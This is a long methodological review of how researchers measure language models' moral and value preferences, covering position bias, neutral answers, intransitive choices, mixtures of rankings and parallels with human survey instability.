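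Neutral answers carry information in some settings. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values from the rest. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. When the model had to take a side on every pair of values, the correlation was about 0.2. Its answers on the pairs it would otherwise have left neutral were presumably mostly noise.

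However, the two neutral answers mean different things. "Equal Preference" is a tie, while "Depends" fits a conditional view, such as that the nurse should report if the error could happen again and otherwise may stay silent. A model with that view could look like the third row of the opening table if one wording hinted at a repeat and the other did not. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, whereas Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends", so combining the two answers into a single "neutral" category would hide a difference between the models.

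A neutral option can also have its own position bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option among three positions in questions about social bias. The model abstained 92.6% of the time when "unknown" came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. The overall abstention rate changed little, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions. Researchers who offer a tie should therefore rotate its position along with those of the other options.

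### Résumés and wall colors

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the position a model favors depends on what the options are. It should not if "always A" simply meant "no preference". They asked three small models to choose the stronger of two résumés or the better of two colors for a child's room, and later repeated the color test with Claude 4 Sonnet. The options in each pair were similar in quality, and the pairs covered four quality levels. The table gives the percentage of choices for the first option at a temperature of 1.

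| Model and task | Highest quality | Second | Third | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colors | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The models favored the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. This does not rule out indifference, since a model could break ties one way for good options and the other way for poor ones. But a model could also produce this pattern without judging the options equal, by accepting the first if it is good enough and otherwise choosing the second. Yin and colleagues suggest a related explanation, in which models compare each option with a reference point learned in training.

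The favored position can also depend on the reply format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, except in GPT-5 mini. That model leaned toward the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its choice in open text, but toward the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. If the model always used the same position to signal "no preference", its lean would not reverse with the format, though it might use a different position for each format.

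Yin and colleagues then looked for preferences that position bias had hidden. At a temperature of 0, even a small position bias can decide every choice. In the nurse example, suppose a model scores reporting 5.1 and silence 5, and adds 0.2 to whichever option comes first. The model always picks the first option, so the pooled score is 0.5. Now add random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first option's score, as a rough stand-in for a temperature of 1. The model picks "report" 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% of the time when it comes second. The pooled score is now 0.625, which reveals the preference for reporting.

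They call a preference *robust* if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0. It is *fragile* if the model's choice depends on the order at temperature 0 but it picks one option more often at temperature 1. If it picks neither option more often even at temperature 1, they count the model as *indifferent*.

The researchers had chosen pairs for which the order of the options tended to decide the model's choice at temperature 0. For the color pairs, order decided at least 98% of choices. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons for each pair, the models had a statistically significant preference in 8 of 12 color pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. Most of these preferences were weak, around 54% to 57%. Llama 3 8B had the strongest color preference, choosing hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time.

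These results contradict the claim that order effects always indicate indifference, but they don't show how often the claim fails, since the pairs were few and selected to be close. They are also less directly relevant to *Utility Engineering*, which sampled at temperature 1 and could have detected some fragile preferences. Even with that sampling, a strong pull toward one position can hide a small preference. Suppose a model leans toward reporting by 0.3 units of log-odds and has a pull of 3 units toward A. It picks "report" 96% of the time when it is option A and 6% of the time when it is option B, for an average of 0.51. A test with 600 answers would usually miss this lean.

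This may have happened with the résumés. Of the seven pairs with no detectable preference, four came from combinations of model and quality level in which position had determined at least 99% of choices in the main experiment. A preference in those pairs would have been almost impossible to detect, so Yin and colleagues' label "indifferent" is not well supported for them either.

### Tests that separate the cases

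A short series of tests can distinguish all four models from the start of this section, though no single test can. The table gives the expected result for each pure case. The last test adds a small reason in favor of reporting, such as a hospital rule that protects staff who admit mistakes.

| Model | Repeat one form | Swap the options | Change the wording | Offer a tie | Add a small reason to report |
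|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | Answers vary | Answers vary | Answers vary | No consistent use of it | Answers still vary |
| Always picks A | Same answer | Verdict reverses | Same answer | Still picks A | Still picks A |
| Depends on the wording | Same answer | Same verdict | Verdict reverses | Keeps its verdict | Keeps its verdict |
| Treats the options as tied | Either | Varies or reverses | No consistent change | Chooses the tie | Reports in both orders |

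The small reason is most useful for telling an exact tie from a preferential gap. A model with a gap would also choose the tie, but the small reason would not be enough to make it report. The researcher would need to check separately that the model treats the hospital rule as a reason to report at all, perhaps by asking it to compare reporting with and without the rule.

Ordinary flip pairs already contain much of this information. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) separates items on which a model makes the same choice in both orders from items that position decides. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the items. Its raw preference for model-written text was 0.63, but among the items that content decided, it was 0.83. A moral survey could likewise report the share of dilemmas that position decided and the model's preference among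 the rest. Readers could then tell whether a score of 0.5 arose because position decided every dilemma or because the model firmly favored the rule in half of them and firmly opposed it in the other half.

Questions with a known tie would show how each model responds when neither option is better. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) gave models pairs of job candidates with identical traits, listed in a different order. Claude refused every time, saying it could not meaningfully distinguish them, and ChatGPT sometimes refused. If a model always picks A on known ties but B on a close moral dilemma, it is probably not just breaking a tie in its usual way. If it picks A on both, the dilemma may be a tie, or the same pull toward A may be hiding a preference. Adding a small reason to one side is then the more useful test.

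## Can one average hide several conflicting views?

When a question has more than two possible answers, or when several questions bear on one another, averaging can produce a position that the model didn't take under any prompt variant. Two classic examples come from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' votes or judgments. In both, voters who are each consistent produce an inconsistent majority view. Here, one model's answer to each prompt variant counts as a vote.

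The Marquis de Condorcet published the older example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives its standard form. Suppose the nurse can report the error to a manager (A), urge the colleague to report it (B) or say nothing (C), and three wordings each produce a different ranking of these options.

| Wording | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
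| 1 | A > B > C | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B > C > A | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | C > A > B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of "yes" | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The pooled scores favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because these preferences form a cycle, they are not *transitive*, and no ranking of the three options matches them. The cycle doesn't show that the model was inconsistent under any one wording, since pooling consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Fitting utilities to these scores would hide the cycle, because the three options would get equal utilities and the model would look indifferent.

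### Verdicts that contradict each other

The other example, the *discursive dilemma*, concerns logically connected judgments. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court that must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. A majority therefore accepts that there was a contract, and a majority accepts that there was a breach, but a majority also rejects liability.

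Suppose a model agrees that the nurse should report the error only if it was serious and a report would help to prevent another. Three wordings could repeat the judges' pattern:

| Wording | Was it serious? | Would a report help? | Should the nurse report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A researcher who pools the answers to the last question gets "say nothing", but pooling the answers to the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from them gives "report". In another of List and Pettit's cases, each of three grounds for giving up a pay rise has majority support among employees, yet every employee opposes giving it up. A researcher who reasons from pooled premises could likewise attribute to a model a conclusion that it rejected under every wording.

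This problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts for every combination of consistent voters if it treats all voters equally and all propositions alike. A survey meets both conditions if it weights its prompt variants equally and applies the same cutoff to every question.

The problem disappears if an odd number of voters can be lined up so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees with the middle voter on every proposition. Prompt variants might meet this condition if they differed only in how cautious they made the model. A researcher could also report only the verdicts supported by more than $(k-1)/k$ of the voters, where $k$ is the number of propositions, because such verdicts cannot contradict one another. In the nurse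 example this threshold is two thirds, and none of the three majorities exceeds it.

Both paradoxes depend on turning shares into verdicts. List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments and set degrees of confidence aside. As probabilities, 2/3 for "serious", 2/3 for "would help" and 1/3 for both are consistent, and they correctly describe the model's answers to a randomly chosen wording. The inconsistency appears when a researcher reads them as the yes-or-no verdicts of a single stance.

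### Testing for a single ranking

The rankings discussed so far each came from a different wording, but Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model can also draw on several rankings when the wording stays the same. They mean that the model's choices look as if they came from several rankings, and they make no claim about its internal mechanism.

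The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 50 types of person from the Moral Machine, such as a male executive or an old woman, some with a signal showing whether the person was crossing legally. For each of the 1,225 pairs, the models had to choose which person a driverless car should sacrifice. The researchers used four wordings, two of which gave the model a role to play, and listed the two people in both orders. They labeled the options with random letters and sampled each prompt repeatedly. For comparison, they used the same procedure to ask which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

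Noise alone can make choices look inconsistent, so the researchers needed a test that allows for it. Suppose each item $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability $p_{ij}$ of choosing $i$ over $j$ depends only on the gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ and never falls as the gap grows. If $i$ scores at least as high as $j$, and $j$ at least as high as $k$, the gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. The choices must therefore satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*:

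$$\text{if } p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}).$$

If a model picks the first item over the second 70% of the time, and the second over the third 80% of the time, it must pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% would fall short by 20 percentage points, even though the choices contain no cycle.

Limited samples produce some shortfalls by chance. To find out how many, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by how often the model chose each one, and fitted a rising curve that converts the difference between two items' rates into a choice probability. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the average shortfall in the real data was larger than chance could explain. GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a full cycle. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete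 rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, whatever the noise. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes that every item is equally noisy. *Utility Engineering* fits a separate variance for each outcome, so its utilities can break their test's condition. With means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875, the first outcome beats the second 84% of the time and the second beats the third 60% of the time, but the first beats the third only 69% of the time. But unequal variances cannot produce a full cycle, so cycles like GPT-OSS's are better evidence against a single ranking.

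### Why the test still fails when the prompt is fixed

The shortfalls could come from mixing wordings that favor different rankings, as in Condorcet's example. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfalls were still significant at the 5% level or better in every case. Their explanation is that separate replies to the same prompt can follow different rankings.

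But position bias remains when the order is fixed. In each of these tests, the item that came earlier in the researchers' list was always printed first, or always second. Suppose a model has a single ranking, with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for items X, Y and Z, and a bias of 1 log-odds unit toward whichever item is printed first. If the researchers print the items in alphabetical order, the model chooses as follows.

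| Printed pair | Log-odds of the first item | Probability of the first item |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | 0 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Y, Z | 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| X, Z | 0 − 1.2 + 1 = −0.2 | 0.45 |

The model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, although it has only one ranking. Averaging over both orders of each pair would remove this cycle, because the effect of order would then apply equally to both items.

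The main test combined both orders, but it also combined the four wordings, so each test leaves open an explanation that the other addresses. A more decisive test would keep one wording and average over the two orders.

The labels may also affect the average. The published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for all of that pair's prompts. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, this would shift the averages for different pairs in different directions.

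### A mixture of rankings

To describe the choices, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. The extended model assumes that each reply follows one of several components, each with its own scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

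Here $\pi_k$ is the share of replies that follow component $k$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that component. Within component $k$, the reply is a coin flip with probability $\alpha_k$, which allows for models whose replies include a claim to be choosing at random. Otherwise the item with the higher score is more likely to win. In the Moral Machine task, the "winner" is the person sacrificed, so a person with a low score is more likely to be spared.

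The fit allows up to five components and favors fewer. The researchers summarize the result with an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$, which is 2 for two equal components and about 1.4 for a split of 90% to 10%. The last column of the table gives the median, across the eight fixed-prompt tests, of the shortfall in strong stochastic transitivity beyond what chance would produce.

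| Respondent | Components, Moral Machine | Components, city populations | Excess shortfall, Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 0.078 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 0.026 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 | 0.039 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – |

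Gemma 4 31B's moral choices fit one ranking, which favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human data, the combined votes of many people, split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma's ranking (a correlation of 0.68). The second, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and people who cross legally over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma's ranking. Averaging these people's votes would hide their disagreement.

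Some of the counts are uncertain. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the Moral Machine did not converge well. DeepSeek's count of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations with five true components, the method recovered the smaller components less accurately.

If competing rankings caused the shortfalls, Gemma 4 31B should have almost none, because it has close to one component and a single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Yet its excess shortfall is larger than GPT-OSS's, which has nearly four components. Position bias could explain this, since it would appear in the fixed-order tests but largely cancel in the mixture fit, which combines both orders.

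The researchers also tested the mixtures by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the hidden choices. They repeated this for each fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted as well as or better than both single-ranking models (one with coin flips and one without), with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. This is good evidence that the extra components capture a real pattern in the choices, because fitting noise would not improve predictions for new pairs.

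But the pattern need not come from separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues name two other known sources of intransitive choices. A model might compare different pairs on different features, such as age for one pair and legality for another. Or its noise might be correlated across items. For example, some replies might happen to give more weight to age, which would shift all the children's scores together. They did not compare the mixture with models of these alternatives, and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings with their data.

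### Same average, different components

Two models can agree on average while their components conflict. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar overall rankings of whom to sacrifice, although some of their components disagreed. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS had dissimilar overall rankings but some similar components. A user who asks once gets a reply from one component, so two models with matching averages could still give that user conflicting advice.

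In an extreme example of this, one model ranks three options A > B > C half the time and C > B > A the other half. Another splits its replies evenly between B > A > C and C > A > B. The two models have no ranking in common, but both choose each option in every pair exactly half the time, as would a model that chose by flipping a coin.

The method could not distinguish these three models however much data the researchers collected, because its fit uses only how many times each item beat each other item. Real data are rarely so symmetrical, and in simulations with a few distinct components the method usually recovered them. Still, the components depend partly on the assumptions of the fit, and nobody has validated them independently. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

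A simpler check is to ask the model for several comparisons in one reply. If the model follows a single ranking within a reply, its choices there should be consistent with one another. For example, if it spares the executive rather than the child, it should also tend to spare the doctor rather than the pregnant woman. Independent random choices would show no such pattern, though correlated noise might.

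The factual tasks give another reason for caution. Cities have only one correct order by population, but the answers of four of the seven models took several components to fit. DeepSeek ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two components that together hold 41% of the weight, and 41st in its largest component. The researchers call this structured confusion, and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral data. The number of components is high in both cases, so it does not separate confusion from plural values. That distinction depends on whether the moral components make sense as ethical outlooks, and Gemma 3 12B's do not fit either of the two main human patterns.

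### Do models rank moral principles?

Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity more directly, using the comparisons of seven moral principles described earlier, which they ran from January to April 2026. Each of the five models answered twelve sets of 21 pairs, one set for each combination of six story groups and two orders, for a total of 60 sets. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so sampling noise could not cause a failure of transitivity.

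They applied three tests to each set. The weakest requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version raises this to 90%. The remaining test asks whether any mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. If so, any three principles must satisfy

$$P_{xz} \ge P_{xy} + P_{yz} - 1.$$

If 90% of the rankings in a mixture put $x$ above $y$, and 90% put $y$ above $z$, then at least 80% do both and so put $x$ above $z$. Seven principles impose further conditions, so the researchers checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings matched all 21 probabilities. The table shows how many of the twelve sets passed.

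| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

One ranking fits more often than a mixture of many because the 50% test puts no limit on how errors vary from pair to pair. Probabilities of 1 for $x$ over $y$, 1 for $y$ over $z$ and 0.5 for $x$ over $z$ pass the test, but no mixture can produce them, because every ranking in it would have to put $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, and therefore $x$ above $z$.

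These results count against both explanations that Chawla and colleagues compared. Bradley–Terry choices, with or without coin flips, are equivalent to mixtures of rankings, so any combination of them would pass the mixture test. In 47 of the 60 sets, neither a single Bradley–Terry ranking nor a mixture of them can match the probabilities exactly. A mixture could still approximate them better than a single ranking does, and predicting held-out choices tests how close the approximation is. The two studies also used different models and questions, and Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning.

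Position bias could explain many of the failures, because each set used only one order. If the earlier example with X, Y and Z is made ten times as decisive, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.98 and 0.12, but a mixture would require the last to be at least 0.96. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the principles that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story group. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order but as the second least bad in the reversed order.

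When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, every model except Llama 4 passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test on average after failing it in all twelve sets, which the researchers call an aggregation artifact. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging sets that all pass the mixture test can't produce a failure, but averaging sets that fail can produce a pass. Averaging also tends to bring probabilities closer to one half, where the test is easy to pass. If all three probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the condition above always holds.

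However, some of the improvement may be real, because the average combines both orders as well as all six groups of stories, and combining the orders reduces position bias. Averaging only the two orders within each group would give 30 sets, which could be tested to see how much intransitivity remains.

People appear more consistent than the models. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) found that all 28 people they tested passed both the 50% test and the mixture test, though a stricter limit on errors fitted poorly. The comparison somewhat favors people, because researchers must estimate human probabilities from repeated choices and allow for sampling noise. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of pooling responses, so it may be fairer to compare people with the models' averages than with the models' separate sets.

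## Does extreme sensitivity show that there is no view to measure?

The case for averaging assumes that a model has a stance and that each prompt variant distorts it a little. A skeptic can reject that assumption with a short argument:

1. An agent with a view on a moral question gives the same answer when only morally irrelevant features of the question change.
2. Language models' answers to moral questions change when only such features change.
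3. So language models have no views on these questions, and an average of their answers describes only the questionnaire.

If the argument is sound, the nurse model's pooled score of 0.65 is only a fact about four prompts. Parts of the argument appear in recent work. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a model whose verdicts change when prompts differ in ways that don't affect their meaning is driven by surface features and has no coherent target. Khan and colleagues conclude that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

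### How strong is the evidence of instability?

Besides their test with a "no preference" option, Khan and colleagues ran several experiments on whether models have stable cultural values, using five leading models from around the end of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, such as how important religion is in your life. The researchers reversed the order of the four answers, or asked for an answer's text instead of its number. Both changes shifted the models' answers, often by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, so a trivial change of format could shift answers by more than countries typically differ.

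This comparison makes the models look worse than the data warrant. On a four-point scale from 0 to 1, neighboring answers are 0.33 apart, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. National averages also lie close together because they smooth out disagreements among many people, whereas a model at temperature 0 is more like a single respondent. Finally, the researchers did not test people in both formats, and people's answers might have shifted too.

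In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters. Changing the number of points on the rating scale shifted the ratings significantly on five dimensions. Rating letters singly instead of in pairs, giving reasons before the rating, and playing a different role each shifted them significantly on three.

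The change of role was less trivial than Khan and colleagues intended. Their hiring manager worked for an organization "focused on improvement and progress", a detail missing from the job applicant and career coach prompts. The role had its largest effect on letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, and a manager at such an organization has a reason to care about outlook.

The other two experiments reveal less about a model's own views, because the models had to answer as people from particular countries would. One tested whether a few of the six cultural dimensions were enough to predict how countries group together on all six. With few dimensions, the predictions were close to chance, but so were predictions from human data. The other compared the models' answers with national averages from human surveys. With a published role-playing prompt, the models' answers were 6.14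 times as far from the human averages as those averages were from one another, and an optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. The models clearly imitated people badly, but a respondent with firm views might do so too. Khan and colleagues do not claim that such surveys are fundamentally invalid, and accept that models' preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum 2026) reports the most dramatic figure for moral questions, with contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical schools: deontology (judging acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (judging them by outcomes) and virtue ethics (focusing on character). Three small models answered each prompt once. AI agents and human annotators then translated the replies into modal logic,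 a formal language for what is necessary, possible or obligatory, and the researchers looked for conflicts between replies to prompts from the same school.

The 78% figure is for the deontological prompts about lying to a mother with dementia, where seven of the nine pairs of replies conflicted. Across all scenarios, schools and models, 19 of the 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. Each prompt got only one reply, so the design cannot separate the effect of the wording from sampling noise.

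The prompts also differ in more than style, since two of them ask about opposite acts and argue for opposite sides. One describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and asks if lying is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her and asks if telling her is morally correct. Both of Llama's replies described the matter as complex and included a case for the compassionate lie. Nokhiz and colleagues identify a conflict between the replies, but few readers would call it a contradiction. One reply makes the answer depend on motives and consequences, while the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm.

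Shaw and colleagues provide better evidence for the second premise. They inserted 60 emotionally charged but irrelevant images and stories into existing moral tests. These distractors could shift models' judgments by over 30%, even in scenarios with a clear answer. Llama 2's preferences about driverless cars also reversed when only the option labels changed. The second premise is therefore true of some models and some questions.

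*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, reports the most damaging result for averaging, a 2024 finding that models' answers to political surveys could become statistically random after researchers corrected for the position of the options. When that happens, balancing the option order removes the apparent opinion along with the bias.

### The same argument about voters

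Political scientists have argued over a similar inference since 1964, when Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. It examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no meaningful belief about these policies and chose answers almost at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

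Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. Achen estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer categories would produce, and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions rather than the respondents.

A little arithmetic shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose that 30% of voters have a fixed view and the other 70% toss a coin. The share who take the same side twice is

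$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65,$$

which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Now suppose that every voter has a fixed view, but each answer reports it correctly only 77.4% of the time. The share is then

$$0.774^2 + 0.226^2 = 0.65.$$

A third interview would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that 47.5% of people take the same side all three times. Their predictions first differ at the fourth interview, where the coin-toss account predicts that 26% of people split their answers two and two, and the error account predicts 18%.

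Interviewing thousands of people four times is expensive, and their opinions may change between interviews, but a researcher can ask a model the same moral question in 100 forms in an afternoon. Each question then gets an average score from 0 to 1 across its forms. If the model has fixed verdicts on some questions and answers the rest at random, these scores should cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1. If it leans one way on every question but often gives the opposite verdict, they should cluster near 0.23 and 0.77. Each verdict must be option A equally often, because otherwise a model that always picks option A would appear to have fixed verdicts. The errors on different forms must also have separate causes. Even then, a position bias could hide a preference and produce a score near 0.5.

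Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On their account, survey answers are neither reports of fixed attitudes nor random guesses. In the interviews they cite, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer after six months, when about 30% would have done so by chance. One teacher strongly favored more government spending, citing a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

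To test the idea, they asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered. Between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. The figure was about 75% when interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering. On this account, an opinion has "both a central tendency and a variance", and an unstable answer can still express something the person really thinks.

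This theory fits some of the variation in models' verdicts. A prompt that mentions the duty to protect a frightened mother emphasizes a different consideration from one that mentions honesty. The theory also predicts that ambivalent people are the easiest to sway, much as models' verdicts flip most often on ambiguous stories. It does not fit the effects of layout. Printing "I report the error" as option B instead of option A gives the model no new consideration about the nurse, so the resulting change is not evidence of a mixed opinion. Researchers should therefore try to cancel layout effects, but report variation that comes from competing considerations as part of the result.

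Zaller and Feldman used the theory to predict that people would answer more consistently if they thought first. But asking people to think first did not make their answers more stable a month later, and it may have made the answers of less politically aware people less stable. A flaw in the comparison could explain part of that result. Reasoning also made models only slightly more consistent when they judged Reddit stories under different instructions.

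### What averaging needed in order to work

The most encouraging precedent for averaging is *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008), which averaged people's answers to many survey questions on the same broad topic, such as government involvement in the economy or moral issues. Most voters had looked incoherent on single questions, but the averages revealed stable preferences that helped explain how people voted. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* also found stable preferences in many policy areas, using a different statistical method on repeated interviews from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s.

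However, these averages combined answers to different questions, not to different wordings of one question. As Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) note, the stable opinions were about broad "issue domains". If a voter dislikes government spending but makes an exception for schools, averaging ten questions about spending preserves the general dislike and treats the exception as error. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) makes the related point that the line between opinion and error depends on how much of an answer is specific to one item. A similar average over moral dilemmas might show that a model generally favors following rules, but it could not show the model's view on the nurse.

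The errors also had to cancel out. Errors are more likely to cancel across separate questions about taxes, welfare and regulation than across ten paraphrases from one template, so for models this depends on how well the researcher balances the prompts. In some of the political surveys, the answers turned out to be random after correcting for position, so averaging them could not reveal a view.

Repeating a question after a long gap is a weaker test of a model's views than of a person's. If a voter gives the same answer two years later, the view has lasted through new experiences and a good deal of forgetting. A model whose weights have not changed computes essentially the same probabilities for the same prompt whenever it is run, so repeating the prompt later mainly checks whether the company has altered the system. Testing a model on a new set of prompt variants is the equivalent of interviewing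 the voter a second time.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a test of this kind by paraphrasing all 18 items of a questionnaire and giving the new version to eight models ten times each. The results closely matched the 32 original scale averages, with a correlation of 0.99 and a mean difference of 0.15 scale points. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models' answers are generally arbitrary. But only the wording changed, so a tendency to choose particular ratings could have affected both versions equally.

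*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) points out that people keep their past experiences and political identities when a question does not mention them, while a model playing a survey respondent has only the identity that the prompt supplies. The defense of averaging people's answers relies on something persisting between interviews, and little persists for a simulated citizen. When a model answers as itself, its trained weights persist, and they could hold a tendency to favor honesty or avoid harm. The averages are supposed to reveal whether they do, so we cannot assume it in advance.

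A real attitude also has marks other than stability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about the people who rate answers for AI training, lists three signs of a non-attitude: the person's answers are inconsistent over time, unrelated to their answers on similar issues, and useless for predicting their behavior. Ansolabehere and colleagues had evidence against the first sign and also against the last, because their averages helped to explain votes. A model's pooled score needs the same kind of support from outside the questionnaire.

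### Human moral judgments also depend on wording

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When that option was described as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

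McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. In studies that showed the two descriptions to different groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results, reduced it to 0.22. If judgments follow a normal curve and one description splits people evenly, the other description would put about 59% of people on one side with an effect of 0.22, and about 69% with an effect of 0.50.

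These figures do not show how many individuals would change their minds. A shift from 50% to 59% could mean that 9 people in 100 changed, or that 29 changed in one direction and 20 in the other. Flip rates for models count changes in both directions, so a 20% flip rate for a model and a 9-point framing effect in people do not show that the model is less stable. A fair comparison would give people and models the same pairs of prompts and calculate the same statistic for both.

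Sauter and Schirmer added context to moral dilemmas and compared average shifts in this way. Large models' verdicts often shifted too much in response to particular linguistic cues but barely changed in scenarios where people's judgments shifted substantially. So models and people may be responding to different things even when their average shifts are similar.

Repeated moral choices can also be fairly orderly. All 28 people in the study that Wasson and colleagues used for comparison passed the 50% ranking test. This is a weak standard, but the language models failed it in 24 of 60 sets.

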